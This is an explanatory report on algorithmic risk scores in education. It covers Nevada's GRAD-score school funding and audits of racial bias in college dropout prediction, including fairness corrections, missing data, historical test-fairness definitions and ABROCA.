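When Wisconsin withdrew its dropout scores in October 2023, Nevada was a few weeks into its first school year of using similar scores to distribute funding. Wisconsin schools did not have to act on DEWS scores, but in Nevada a school receives about $3,000 a year in extra funding for each student with a low score. The costly error is therefore failing to identify an at-risk student, which leaves the school without the extra money. Because the state funds a fixed share of students, each student wrongly identified as at risk also takes a funded place from another.

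### From free lunches to a graduation score

Nevada used to count every student who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches as "at risk". Most other states still define the term mainly by family poverty, according to the Commission on School Funding (2025), which advises Nevada on its formula. Lunch eligibility had become a poor proxy for risk because federal rules now let a school offer free meals to everyone if as few as 25% of its students qualify, down from 40%. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that officials expected the lunch count to reach 380,000, more than 78% of the state's students.

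A 2023 law redefined at-risk students as the 20% who most need help to graduate. The law, quoted in the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, lets the State Board of Education choose the measure. Nevada uses the GRAD (Graduation Related Analytic Data) score, a product of Infinite Campus, the private company whose software already held the state's student records.

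The score runs from 50 to 150, and a lower score means a student is less likely to graduate on time. A machine-learning model calculates it using 70 to 75 inputs, including grades, test scores, absences, misconduct and household size. The company has published the list of inputs but keeps their weights secret. A school therefore cannot work out why a student received a particular score, and colleges that buy closed commercial models have the same problem.

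On 1 October each year, the state finds the score that separates the lowest-scoring fifth of students from the rest. In the first year it was 72. Each student at or below that score adds 35% of the basic amount to the school's funding for the following year. In 2024–25 the basic amount was $9,414, so an at-risk student added about $3,295. Students who are learning English or have a disability bring other funding instead, because Nevada does not fund a student under two categories at once.

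Because of the one-year delay, students who qualify may have already left the school. One charter school leader told the commission that only three of his 800 students had qualified, and all three had already graduated.

### How 288,000 became 63,000

The number of eligible students fell from about 288,000 to 63,000 in a year. The law sets the number counted as needing help at a fifth of students, or about 97,000 of the state's 485,000. Nevada Department of Education figures show 97,395 students in the lowest fifth, and 63,049 after the state removed those it already funded as English learners or for special education. The lowest fifth would have contained about 97,000 students whether the scores were accurate or random. A New York Times story, reprinted by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, said the AI system had calculated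 that the state's earlier estimate was far too high, but the system does not estimate how many students need help.

Nevada made two policy choices. It changed the target from poverty to the risk of not graduating, which altered which students had priority for funding. It also set the threshold at the lowest fifth, which determined how many students were funded. That number would have fallen about as far if the state had kept poverty as the target but funded only the poorest fifth.

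Nevada could have set the threshold almost anywhere. Educate Nevada Now (2024), a group that campaigns for more school funding, obtained public records that included a promotional video from Infinite Campus. The group says a key selling point was that customers could adjust the score to fit the number of students they wanted to serve. Infinite Campus's founder, Charlie Kratsch, says the company takes no part in deciding where a state sets the threshold. But Nevada adopted the company's categories, in which the lowest 5% of scores are high risk and the next 15% medium risk.

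State officials defend the threshold by noting that about 19% of Nevada's students fail to graduate on time. However, a threshold that always labels a fifth of students as at risk cannot respond to changes in need. The share would stay the same if every student became more likely to graduate, or if a pandemic set everyone back. The threshold also creates a sharp cutoff. In the first year, a student with a score of 72 brought in $3,137 and a student with a score of 73 brought in nothing. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) proposes a sliding scale, with some money for every low-income student and more for those in greatest need.

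Even a perfectly accurate score would leave out a homeless student who is likely to graduate. At one campus in Henderson, more than 250 children came from low-income families and about a dozen were homeless, but none counted as at risk. A graduation forecast also reflects whatever help a student is already getting. If a school keeps poor students on track with tutoring and food parcels, their scores may be too high for the school to receive funding for that help.

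### Which schools gained and lost

The state's figures show that most districts received more at-risk money under the new rule, even though they had far fewer eligible students.

| | Students, 2022–23 | Students, 2023–24 | Money, 2022–23 | Money, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark County (Las Vegas) | 214,782 | 52,655 | $51.8m | $165.3m |
| Washoe County (Reno) | 17,991 | 4,912 | $4.3m | $15.4m |
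| Carson City | 2,561 | 289 | $0.67m | $0.91m |
| Mater Academy of Nevada (charter schools) | 1,951 | 45 | $0.47m | $0.14m |
| Whole state | 271,618 | 63,049 | $66.9m | $197.8m |

(The state's total for 2022–23 is lower than the 288,000 in press reports. It may or may not leave out English learners and students in special education, as the later figure does.)

Total at-risk funding tripled, so a typical school could have twelve of every thirteen students removed from its at-risk count and still receive about as much money. Only three of the 17 districts received less than before. Mater lost 70% of its at-risk money, although almost all its students are poor, learning English or both.

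Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent in the education department, argues that $200 a student buys no useful services. According to the state, average funding per student was $246 under the old rule and $3,138 under the new one. The rise came partly from a larger total. If the state had divided the $197.8 million among all the students on the old list, schools would have received about $728 for each one. That is less than a quarter of the new amount, which supports her argument for concentrating the money, but Mater would have received about $1.4 million instead of $141,000.

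### The records behind the scores

One input is how often students and their parents log in to the school's website to check grades. Parents may rarely log in because they work nights, have a poor internet connection, speak limited English or lack interest. Because the weights are secret, it is impossible to say how much logins affect a score. If frequent logins raise a score, a school that persuades parents to use the website could lose money.

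Records can also be missing. Kratsch told Lieberman that the model is more likely to be wrong about an eleventh grader who has just arrived from a state that does not use the company's software. It is also less accurate for a third grader than for a ninth grader who has been in the same state since kindergarten. He argued that such errors matter less across a large population. That is true if some scores are too high and others too low, but a school with many new arrivals may have the same kind of error repeatedly.

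An evaluation by the Guinn Center, a research group, found that some principals did not know what the 75 inputs were and so may not have been recording the right data (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*). If a school fails to record absences or misconduct, its students may appear to be at lower risk than they are and the school may receive less money for them, which is a form of measurement bias. The funding rule also gives schools a financial reason to record every incident.

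In its first year, the model used race, sex and country of birth. Because girls graduate more often, a girl could be rated at lower risk than a boy with the same record and bring her school no extra funding. Kratsch said the company removed these inputs before the 2024–25 school year "under political pressure". They probably still affected what schools received that year, since funding is based on the previous October's scores. The language spoken at home, a likely proxy for ethnicity, was still an input in 2024, and in January 2025 the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* still listed immigrant status as an input. Removing race may also have reduced funding for some Black students' schools, if including it had lowered those students' scores.

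### WestEd's evaluation

The State Board asked for an analysis of which students were being identified as at risk, and the research organisation WestEd published *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025. It examined the students in the lowest fifth in October 2023, when the model still used race and sex.

| Group | Identified as at risk |
|---|---|
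| Black | 46% |
| Hispanic | 23% |
| White | 9% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Boys | 24% |
| Girls | 17% |

These rates alone do not establish bias, because the groups may differ just as much in how often they fail to graduate. A high rate also brings funding here, so the greater worry is students whom the score wrongly rates as safe. To count these students in each group, researchers would have to follow the groups to graduation, which Tanner and colleagues did not do.

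The score can be checked against other signs of need. Of the students it identified as at risk, 96% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, but so did 82% of all students, so choosing students at random would have done nearly as well. Direct certification is a more informative measure. It automatically enrols children in free lunches when their families receive certain public benefits, and it covered 74% of the students identified as at risk but only 42% of all students.

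At-risk students also did much worse on tests. In English, 60% were at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26% of other students, and in maths the figures were 70% and 32%. This gap arises partly because past test scores help to determine the GRAD score. Many struggling students still did not count as at risk, including 61% of those at the lowest level in English.

WestEd concludes that the score targets money more precisely than a broad category such as poverty would, but only "assuming" that the algorithm accurately identifies students at risk of not graduating. The best evidence for that assumption comes from the company, which has shown Nevada figures indicating its predictions are right about 95% of the time. Lieberman had a professor of educational technology review the company's 2019 description of the model, and the professor also found its methods largely sound.

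Of every 1,000 students, Nevada places 200 in the lowest fifth, and about 190 will not graduate on time. If the 95% accuracy applied to Nevada's threshold, the score would make 50 errors, 30 of them false alarms and 20 missed students, so 85% of its flags would be right. In Wisconsin, where fewer students fail to graduate, only 26% of flags were right. Such accuracy is hard to believe for third graders, who are nine years from graduating, so the company probably used a different threshold or tested mainly older students.

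Black students make up about 120 of every 1,000 students in Nevada. If 30 of the 50 errors concerned them, the model would be right for 75% of Black students and 98% of everyone else. Neither the company nor the state appears to have published the model's accuracy by race, sex or any other group.

### Students who leave the category

The number of students funded as at-risk fell slightly in the score's second year, from 63,047 to 60,793, but many of the students were different. WestEd's *Nevada's At-risk Indicator* (2025), a presentation to the commission, reports that 47% of the first group had left the category a year later: 27% because their scores changed, 17% because they left the state's public schools, and 3% because they moved to funding for English learners or special education. If Nevada had used direct certification, 28% would have left, including 12% because their families' status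 changed.

The count changed more in some districts than it did statewide. Clark County's fell by only 49 students, while Washoe's fell by 36% and Lincoln County's rose by 63%, from 43 students to 70. Washoe's at-risk funding dropped from $15.4 million to $10.4 million. Washoe's count would have fallen by 7% under direct certification.

Educate Nevada Now's *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE* calls it "punishing success" when students who improve lose the money that may have helped them. It reports that Clark County lost $36 million in at-risk funding in the 2025–26 school year. A school that lifted 30 students just above the funding threshold would lose almost $100,000 at the 2024–25 rate.

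The harm from losing this funding depends on why students' scores rose. If they no longer need help, close targeting should move the money to others. If the help keeps them above the threshold, they may fall back once it ends. Many may not have improved at all. Scores can change daily, so students picked for unusually low scores on one day will tend to score higher later, and the company also refits the model about once a year, which can change scores. WestEd's figures do not separate these causes.

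Funding more students would reduce the turnover but leave less money for each. About 143,000 students would have qualified through direct certification in 2023–24. Dividing the following year's $200 million among them would have given about $1,400 each, less than half the actual amount per student.

Nobody has shown how much the money helps at either level. The closest evidence is WestEd's study of schools with the state's lowest rating, which teach 39% of Nevada's at-risk students and receive extra support for the whole school. In Clark County, the rating raised maths scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all students and 0.20 for at-risk students, though the second result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

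### Attempts to change the rule

The Commission on School Funding voted in March 2024 to remove the one-fifth rule from the law and let the State Board set the number of at-risk students every two years. The rule was still law in May 2026, when the commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed it as one of four possible subjects for the one bill the commission may propose for the next regular session.

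The board can replace the GRAD score without a new law. In October 2025, one of its subcommittees discussed counting students as at-risk if they come from low-income families and work below grade level (Nevada State Board of Education, *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting*, 2025). Schools could easily check such a rule, but the subcommittee still aimed to identify about a fifth of students. It made no decision.

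After hearing WestEd's results that November, commission members asked for ways to smooth the yearly swings and for a simpler index that would approximate the GRAD score with fewer inputs (Commission on School Funding, *Meeting Minutes Summary*, 2025). Such an index would let schools see why a student qualified, but it would reproduce many of the score's errors. In February 2026, the commission supported letting schools receive money for more than one of a student's needs, except special education, once the state provides more funding.

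The Nevada Department of Education's *June 12, 2026 Commission on School Funding (CSF) Support Materials* (2026) include a draft of the commission's bill. By late November, officials were working on broader plans to prevent sharp swings in school budgets as enrolment falls, according to The Nevada Independent's *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (2026). The state appears to still be using the GRAD score.

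## Predicting who will finish college in the United States

Many American colleges score their students' risk of dropping out, and each decides how to use the scores. A college may offer a high-risk student a tutor, suggest an easier degree or, if it scores applicants, refuse admission. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 89% of nearly 1,000 colleges and universities reported investing in predictive analytics. Because companies rarely reveal how their models work, the researchers built similar ones from public data. The journal AERA Open published the study in 2024.

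### Errors by race in a national survey

The data came from the Education Longitudinal Study, a federal survey that followed a nationally representative sample of students who were in tenth grade in 2002. Gándara and colleagues selected those who had attended a four-year college and predicted whether each would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. They used 27 common inputs, including family background, grades and facts about the student's high school.

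The researchers compared four types of model. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, while a decision tree sorts students with a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, and a support vector machine draws a boundary between likely graduates and everyone else. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the students, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random divisions of the data. On average, the models made correct predictions for 77% of students, with no significant difference between types. Predicting that every student would graduate would have been correct about 70% of the time.

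These are the results for the random forest.

| | Actually graduated | Predicted to graduate | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

The model exaggerated the differences between groups. White and Black students' graduation rates differed by 16 percentage points, but the predicted rates differed by 24, mainly because the model greatly overestimated White students' graduation rate.

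The threshold may be partly responsible, since models like these usually predict whichever outcome they rate as more likely. Suppose every student in one group has a 45% chance of dropping out, every student in another has a 55% chance, and the inputs contain nothing else that helps predict who will drop out. The model will predict that everyone in the first group will graduate and everyone in the second will drop out.

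Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models were less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. That is true among students who graduated, but the rates in the table imply that the random forest was correct for 73% to 76% of students in all four groups. Its errors differed by group. It more often predicted that Black and Hispanic graduates would not finish, and it much more often predicted that White and Asian students who did not finish would graduate.

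If a college used such a model for admissions, it would wrongly reject a larger share of the Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If it used the model to offer tutoring, about two-thirds of the White students who needed help would not get it. Bird, Castleman and Song seem to have found the opposite in their own models of course and degree completion, whose bias could leave at-risk Black students with less help than White students at lower risk. As in Wisconsin, both findings can be true. By the rates in the table, almost half of the White students whom the random forest expected to fail went on to graduate, compared with about a quarter of the Black students. A college that gave equal help to everyone expected to fail would therefore give White students as much help as Black students, even though the White students were at lower risk on average.

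The survey's students are now about forty, and a college today would train its model on its own recent records, so that model's error rates could be quite different. The results for Black and Hispanic students also varied more from one random division of the data to the next, because the survey included fewer of them.

### Corrections before and during training

Gándara and colleagues then tried four standard corrections, two that change the data before training and two that change the training itself. They left out methods that alter a model's finished predictions, partly because they thought colleges would find those harder to accept. All four required them to divide students into two groups, so they put White and Asian students in one and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students in the other.

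Reweighting changes how much each past student counts in training. The usual formula is

weight = share of all students with that outcome / share of the student's group with that outcome

Suppose 72% of the first group and 60% of the second graduated, and 69% of all students did. Each graduate in the second group then counts as 1.15 students (0.69/0.60), and each non-graduate as 0.78 (0.31/0.40). With the first group weighted the same way, both groups have a graduation rate of 69%, so group and outcome are no longer linked in the data the model learns from.

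Reweighting barely reduced the bias in the random forest, although it worked better in the linear models. Gándara and colleagues conclude that a shortage of successful minority students in the data was not a major cause of the bias. A more likely explanation, which Anahideh gave Education Week (2024), is that inputs such as college entrance scores are closely linked to race. Low scores can also be a less accurate sign of failure for Black and Hispanic students, and reweighting does not change those scores.

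The second correction, the disparate impact remover, changes the inputs so that they no longer reveal a student's group. It typically keeps each student's rank within the group and moves the groups' values together. If the 80th percentile on a test is 1,300 in one group and 1,200 in the other, students at that rank in either group might get 1,250. The method reduced the bias against all the disadvantaged groups, especially Black students, but the model still favoured Asian students. The method can also give two students with the same real score different adjusted scores. *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* (2026) examines how much such methods alter student data and compares methods that alter it by similar amounts.

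Exponentiated gradient reduction makes fairness part of the training. The computer repeatedly fits a model, measures the gap between the groups and changes the students' weights to reduce it. This method was the most effective of the four corrections. It reduced the bias against Black and Hispanic students whether the researchers compared predicted graduation rates, false alarms, missed students or the last two together.

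*Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) reports that corrections during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. That result would be excellent for a model used in admissions, but it is not enough to judge one that allocates support. A model could reach 2% by predicting that nearly every Hispanic student would graduate, and it would then miss most of those who needed help.

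The fourth correction, a meta-classifier, searches for the most accurate model that satisfies a chosen fairness rule. It reduced the gaps in error rates but not the gap in predicted graduation, and its results varied more with how the data was divided. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Such a large gain is surprising because a fairness rule normally restricts a model. Other researchers should reproduce it before a college relies on it.

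The other corrections lowered accuracy by only 1% to 2%, but none removed the gaps completely. Combining several races into one group also limits these methods, because a correction can bring the two combined groups closer together while Black and Hispanic students still get different results.

### Race as an input

Each of these corrections requires knowing the race of the students in the training data. Whether a model should also use race to predict an individual's future is a separate question, which became a public controversy in March 2021. The Markup reported that universities were using race in this way through Navigate, advising software from the company EAB that more than 500 colleges used. According to Feathers, who carried out the investigation, EAB trained its models on two to ten or more years of each college's own records.

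The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) reports that the software at four universities (Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M) rated Black students "high risk" at up to four times the rate of White students. Race was among the most influential inputs at several of the universities that The Markup examined.

Those ratios do not show how much of the difference was error, because The Markup had totals of risk scores but no record of who later dropped out. But a model can exaggerate a real gap. In the national survey, Black students failed to graduate about 1.6 times as often as White students, while the random forest predicted failure for them 2.5 times as often.

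Navigate could harm students by influencing which subject they studied. Advisers saw a student's risk level and could use a feature called Major Explorer to see how the risk might fall if the student changed subject. Experts told The Markup that this would push Black students out of science and mathematics.

An EAB executive, Ed Venit, replied that universities chose their own inputs, and that the option to include race was meant to highlight disparities and push colleges to act on them. Texas A&M administrators did not know that their model used race, so including it was unlikely to have had that effect there. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that the university stopped showing the scores to advisers and asked EAB for models without race. Houston made no changes. EAB said its partner colleges disagreed about demographic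 data and that it would review the matter with them.

*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case against using race as a predictor. It describes a study that predicted course grades more accurately by including race. Among students with identical assignment marks and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group tended to get lower final grades. The study presented the extra accuracy as a success, but Baker and colleagues argue that the model had learned the instructors' bias, and that telling those instructors the students were at risk would not correct it.

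They also argue that race makes a prediction less useful. An adviser can help a student who misses classes, but cannot act on the student's race. If race and absences are correlated, a model may give race some of the weight it would otherwise give absences, which hides the problem the adviser could address. The part of the score that depends on race also stays the same however much the student improves. Students from advantaged groups can lose out too, since a wealthy White student who is failing several classes may seem less likely to drop out than he is.

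Racial categories also combine people with little in common. In Seattle, nearly 40% of students recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so an average for the whole category may describe many of them badly.

The main argument against deleting race from a model's data, which Iris Palmer of the think tank New America put to The Markup, is that proxies such as a student's high school remain. A college that deletes the race column may therefore keep the bias and lose the means of finding it. Baker and colleagues keep race in the records so that a model's errors can be checked by group. To deal with proxies, they distinguish inputs that matter only because they stand in for race or poverty from those that affect dropout themselves. For example, poverty can cause absences, but frequent absences are a warning sign for students of any income.

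Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, tested the effect directly with 93,457 campus students and 24,198 online students at a large public university. They used first-term grades and other records to predict who would not return the following autumn. One version of the model also used the student's gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student's parents had gone to college. They trained both versions on earlier years and tested them on students who entered in 2018.

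The extra inputs made almost no difference. On campus, both versions made correct predictions for 83.9% of students and identified 54.1% of the dropouts. Online, accuracy was 75.8% with the extra inputs and 75.6% without them. Among on-campus students, error rates differed between groups by about the same amount in both versions.

Yu and colleagues found that the four attributes by themselves predicted dropout very poorly. The other inputs were also poor predictors of every attribute except gender. Palmer's warning about proxies therefore applied only weakly at this university, at least for race, though it may apply more at a college whose records include postcodes and high schools.

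Adding the attributes slightly changed the model's ranking of students by risk. On campus, minority students moved down by an average of 23 places in a list of 14,275, and other students moved up by 13. Yu and colleagues see this as a small correction of existing inequality and a reason to include the attributes. They add that leaving race out can amount to a "colorblind" defence of the status quo. But if the students at the top of the list get a tutor, moving minority students down takes help away from a group that drops out more often.

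The evidence favours leaving race out of the prediction when a college already has students' grades, because including it adds little accuracy and risks lowering advisers' expectations. The choice is harder for new students. In *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine. Demographics and high-school results mattered most for predicting dropout at enrolment, but college performance soon became more important. Race may therefore seem most useful for new students, but advisers also know least about them, so a label could most easily shape their opinion at that stage.

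Glandorf and colleagues also found that college grades predicted dropout better for students from disadvantaged backgrounds than for others. Using a single formula for all students may therefore cause aggregation bias.

### Missing records

Anyone building a model must also decide how to handle students with incomplete records. Gándara and colleagues deleted these students for their main results. They left a closer study of the problem to *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success* (Nezami, Haghighat and colleagues, 2024). An earlier paper from the same team, *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021), shows how much deletion can change the data.

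Anahideh and colleagues used a longer list of variables from the same national survey. A third of students had no answer about their relationship with teachers, a quarter had no figure for student loans, and 7% had no first-year college grades. No variable was missing for more than a third of students, but only 22% had complete records because different students had different gaps. The graduation rates in this table are for the students set aside for testing.

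| | All students | With complete records | Share kept | Graduation rate, all | Graduation rate, complete records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 617 | 121 | 20% | 73% | 77% |
| Black | 566 | 94 | 17% | 54% | 68% |
| Hispanic | 451 | 92 | 20% | 62% | 76% |
| Multiracial | 237 | 41 | 17% | 64% | 78% |
| White | 3,650 | 887 | 24% | 72% | 73% |

Deleting incomplete records removed a larger share of Black students than of White students, and the Black and Hispanic students who remained were unusually successful. The graduation gap between White and Black students shrank from 18 percentage points to 5. These rates are rough because the test data included only 19 Black students with complete records. Still, a college that deleted incomplete records could easily conclude that it had no problem.

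The alternative is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate. The simplest version uses the average for all students, and another uses the average for the students whose other answers are most similar. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with different plausible values and combines the results to preserve the uncertainty. Any of these methods can introduce errors. For example, two-thirds of the students in the survey are White, so an overall average used to fill in a Black student's missing grade mostly reflects White students' grades.

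Imputing missing data made the models more accurate but widened the measured gaps between groups. The choice between the three imputation methods had little effect on fairness. The predicted graduation rate was 4 percentage points higher for White students than for Black students when incomplete records were deleted, and 15 points higher when missing values were imputed. For Black and Hispanic students, the disparity in how often a model wrongly predicted that non-graduates would finish also grew, while the disparity in how often it wrongly predicted that graduates would not finish changed little.

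Anahideh and colleagues conclude that imputation introduces bias, but suggest that the larger number of minority students in the test may explain the wider gaps. The graduation rates support this explanation, because imputation brought back many Black students who had not graduated. The gap in predictions would therefore widen even if every estimate were correct. Deletion looked fairer at least partly because it left out the students most likely to struggle.

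The study is better evidence about missing data than about early warning, because its variables include students' total college credits and their employment at the final interview, eight years after high school. Colleges would not have this information when deciding which students to help.

Yu and colleagues gave the model an extra input that marked when a grade, test score or subject was missing. The model could then learn whether students without a test score were less likely to finish college. This avoids treating an estimate of the missing value as a fact, but if one group more often lacks a score, the marker can become a proxy for that group.

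### Moving a model to other colleges and years

A college with few students may want to use a model trained elsewhere, or add older records to its own data. Either way, the model learns from more examples, but the additional students may differ from the ones it will score.

A college can predict dropout well by borrowing models trained at other universities. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) tested dropout models that universities had trained on their own students. Combining the predictions of models from other universities gave performance statistically indistinguishable from a local model's, even though the borrowed models had used no local data. Borrowing did not make the predictions less fair, which is reassuring for a small college, but it did not make them fairer either. This was also true for groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as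 race and gender together. The study found no sign that the more accurate models were less fair.

Older records can make a model less accurate for one group if that group's circumstances have changed more than another's. Suppose the share of first-generation students who return for a second year has risen by 2 points a year for ten years, from 62% to 80%, while the share for other students has stayed at 85%. A model that relied on ten-year averages would predict that 71% of first-generation students will return, 9 points below the latest figure, but its prediction for other students would be correct. Using only the last three years would reduce the error to 2 points but leave less than a third of the student records for training.

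*When the Past Misleads* (2025) studied this trade-off by training models on data from progressively longer periods and examining how unequal changes between groups affected fairness. It found complex effects on groups defined by several characteristics, so a college cannot assume that more data will make its predictions fairer. Navigate's models used records that went back much further at some universities than at others, so the fairness of their predictions could have differed between universities for this reason.

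## Auditing a model for bias

An auditor can check a finished student model for bias without seeing how it works. The auditor needs the model's scores, a record of what later happened to the students, and each student's race, sex or other group. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor has to choose which errors to compare, and the groups of most concern often have too few students to measure the model's errors reliably.

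### Test fairness in the 1960s and 1970s

Psychologists had to choose between the same kinds of error long before machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by employers and by universities that receive federal money, so researchers needed a way to tell whether a hiring or admissions test discriminated. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) show in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that by 1976 these researchers had proposed many of the definitions of fairness that computer scientists proposed again after 2011.

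Anne Cleary of ETS proposed the earliest mathematical definition of test bias in 1966. If a single line is used to predict all students' college grades from their test scores, the test is biased for any group whose predicted grades are consistently too high or too low. Cleary applied this definition to the SAT, the American college entrance test, at three state-supported colleges. She identified students' race from an admissions office's records, a list from the civil-rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased in their favour, although prejudiced grading in college would produce the same result.

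Thorndike objected in 1971 that Cleary's definition ignored who was selected. He wanted the number of people selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. Two years later, Nancy Cole proposed selecting the same share of the people who would succeed from each group. That year Linn also described, without endorsing it, the rule now called predictive parity, which requires that the same share of those selected from each group succeed.

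Darlington showed in 1971 that such definitions conflict because they set different limits on how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Let *g* be the correlation between group membership and later success, and *v* the correlation between test scores and later success. Under simplifying assumptions, the definitions give these limits, with an example for *g* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5.

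| Definition | Fair correlation between group and score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction line for every group (Cleary) | *g*/*v* | 0.40 |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike) | *g* | 0.20 |
| Equal scores for people who are equally successful | *g* × *v* | 0.10 |
| No difference in scores between groups | 0 | 0 |

The first three answers agree only if the test predicts perfectly (*v* = 1) or the groups are equally successful (*g* = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found much the same exceptions in 2016. Oddly, Cleary's definition allows a test's scores to differ more between groups the worse the test predicts. At *v* = 0.25, the permitted correlation doubles to 0.80. Thorndike's definition is the middle one of the three, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

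Research on these definitions largely stopped after 1976. Several of the researchers had concluded that the choice of definition depends on values, which statistics cannot settle, and Cole wrote in 2001 that the field had never agreed on a method. Congress settled one question in 1991, when it banned ranking job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group, as the US Employment Service had done since 1981.

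Test designers still use a more modest technique from that period, called differential item functioning. They compare people of equal ability and look for questions that one group gets wrong more often. They can then find out why, and drop the question if necessary. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest doing the same with a model's inputs. An auditor could, for instance, take students with the same predicted chance of graduating and check whether one group has far more absences. The technique can miss bias that affects every question equally, because designers usually measure ability by the score on the whole test.

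### The area between two curves

Cleary treated fairness as a property of a test, and Thorndike as a property of the way people use it. The best-known measure designed for student models, the Absolute Between-ROC Area (ABROCA), fits Cleary's view. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) tested models separately on each group, or slice, of students and used ABROCA to express the difference in performance as one number.

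For each group, the auditor draws a ROC curve of dropouts caught against false alarms. If *R*ₐ(*x*) and *R*ᵦ(*x*) are the shares caught in two groups when a fraction *x* of the graduates get false alarms, then

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |*R*ₐ(*x*) − *R*ᵦ(*x*)| d*x*

This is the area between the two curves, which equals the average gap in the share of dropouts caught across all false-alarm rates.

The area under each curve is the group's AUC, but subtracting one AUC from the other isn't enough to compare the curves. The table shows why with an invented example, in which straight lines connect the points on each curve.

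| False-alarm rate | Dropouts caught, Group A | Dropouts caught, Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| 33% | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 40% | 70% | 80% | −10 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Both groups have an AUC of 0.70. The region where the model does better for Group A is a triangle with a base of 1/3 and a height of 0.2, so its area is 0.033. The region where it does better for Group B has a base of 2/3 and a height of 0.1, which also gives 0.033. Subtracting the AUCs cancels the two regions, while ABROCA adds them, giving 0.067. The difference matters to a college with few tutors, which has to keep false alarms low. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the model would find 60 of every 100 dropouts in Group A but only 40 in Group B.

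Gardner and colleagues applied the measure to five published methods for predicting who would drop out of free online courses. They used data from 44 courses with more than four million learners. They trained each model on earlier runs of a course and tested it on the latest run, using students' first three weeks of activity. They compared men with women.

| Model | Average ABROCA | Average AUC |
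|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.653 |
| Support vector machine | 0.031 | 0.693 |
| Decision tree | 0.028 | 0.715 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.018 | 0.558 |

Across all the courses and models, accuracy and ABROCA were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so the researchers saw no sign that developers must give up accuracy to gain fairness. The decision tree, for example, was the most accurate model and had a lower ABROCA than three of the others. But ABROCA means little without the AUC, because a model can have a low ABROCA and still predict poorly. Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA but predicted little better than chance. A model that scored students at random would have an even lower ABROCA, because its ROC curves for the two groups would lie along the same diagonal.

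ABROCA also leaves out the threshold a school uses. Each curve depends only on how the model ranks students within one group. If a company added 20 points to every Black student's risk score, neither curve would change, but at any fixed threshold the model would probably flag many more Black students. An auditor who calculated only ABROCA could have missed a fault of this kind in Wisconsin's dropout scores, which understated White students' chances more than other students'.

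Gardner and colleagues regard the omission of a fixed threshold as an advantage, because developers often don't know which threshold a school will choose, and one model may serve several purposes. That is a good reason for a developer to compare models using ABROCA. They add that an auditor can restrict the calculation to part of the curve. But a school that has already set its threshold should count the false alarms and missed students at that threshold.

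### Chance and small groups

Even a perfectly fair model will have an ABROCA above zero, because each group's curve is based on a limited number of students and varies by chance. A chance difference between the curves adds area whichever group it favours, so for a fair model chance can only raise ABROCA. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that was equally good for two groups of equal size, with an AUC of 0.8 for both. With 100 students in the test data, the median ABROCA was 0.08, higher than in the invented example above. With 500 students it was 0.04, and with 1,000 it was 0.03. Chance inflated ABROCA more when one group was much smaller than the other or one outcome was rare, and most when both were true, as they often are in dropout prediction.

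The online courses averaged about 25,000 students each in the test data. If chance values keep shrinking with the square root of the sample size, a fair model would score about 0.006 in a balanced course of that size, so the averages of 0.018 to 0.035 probably reflect more than chance. Gardner and colleagues also found higher ABROCA values in courses where men were either a very large majority or less than about 45% of the students, but this finding is less secure because chance alone would produce some of that pattern.

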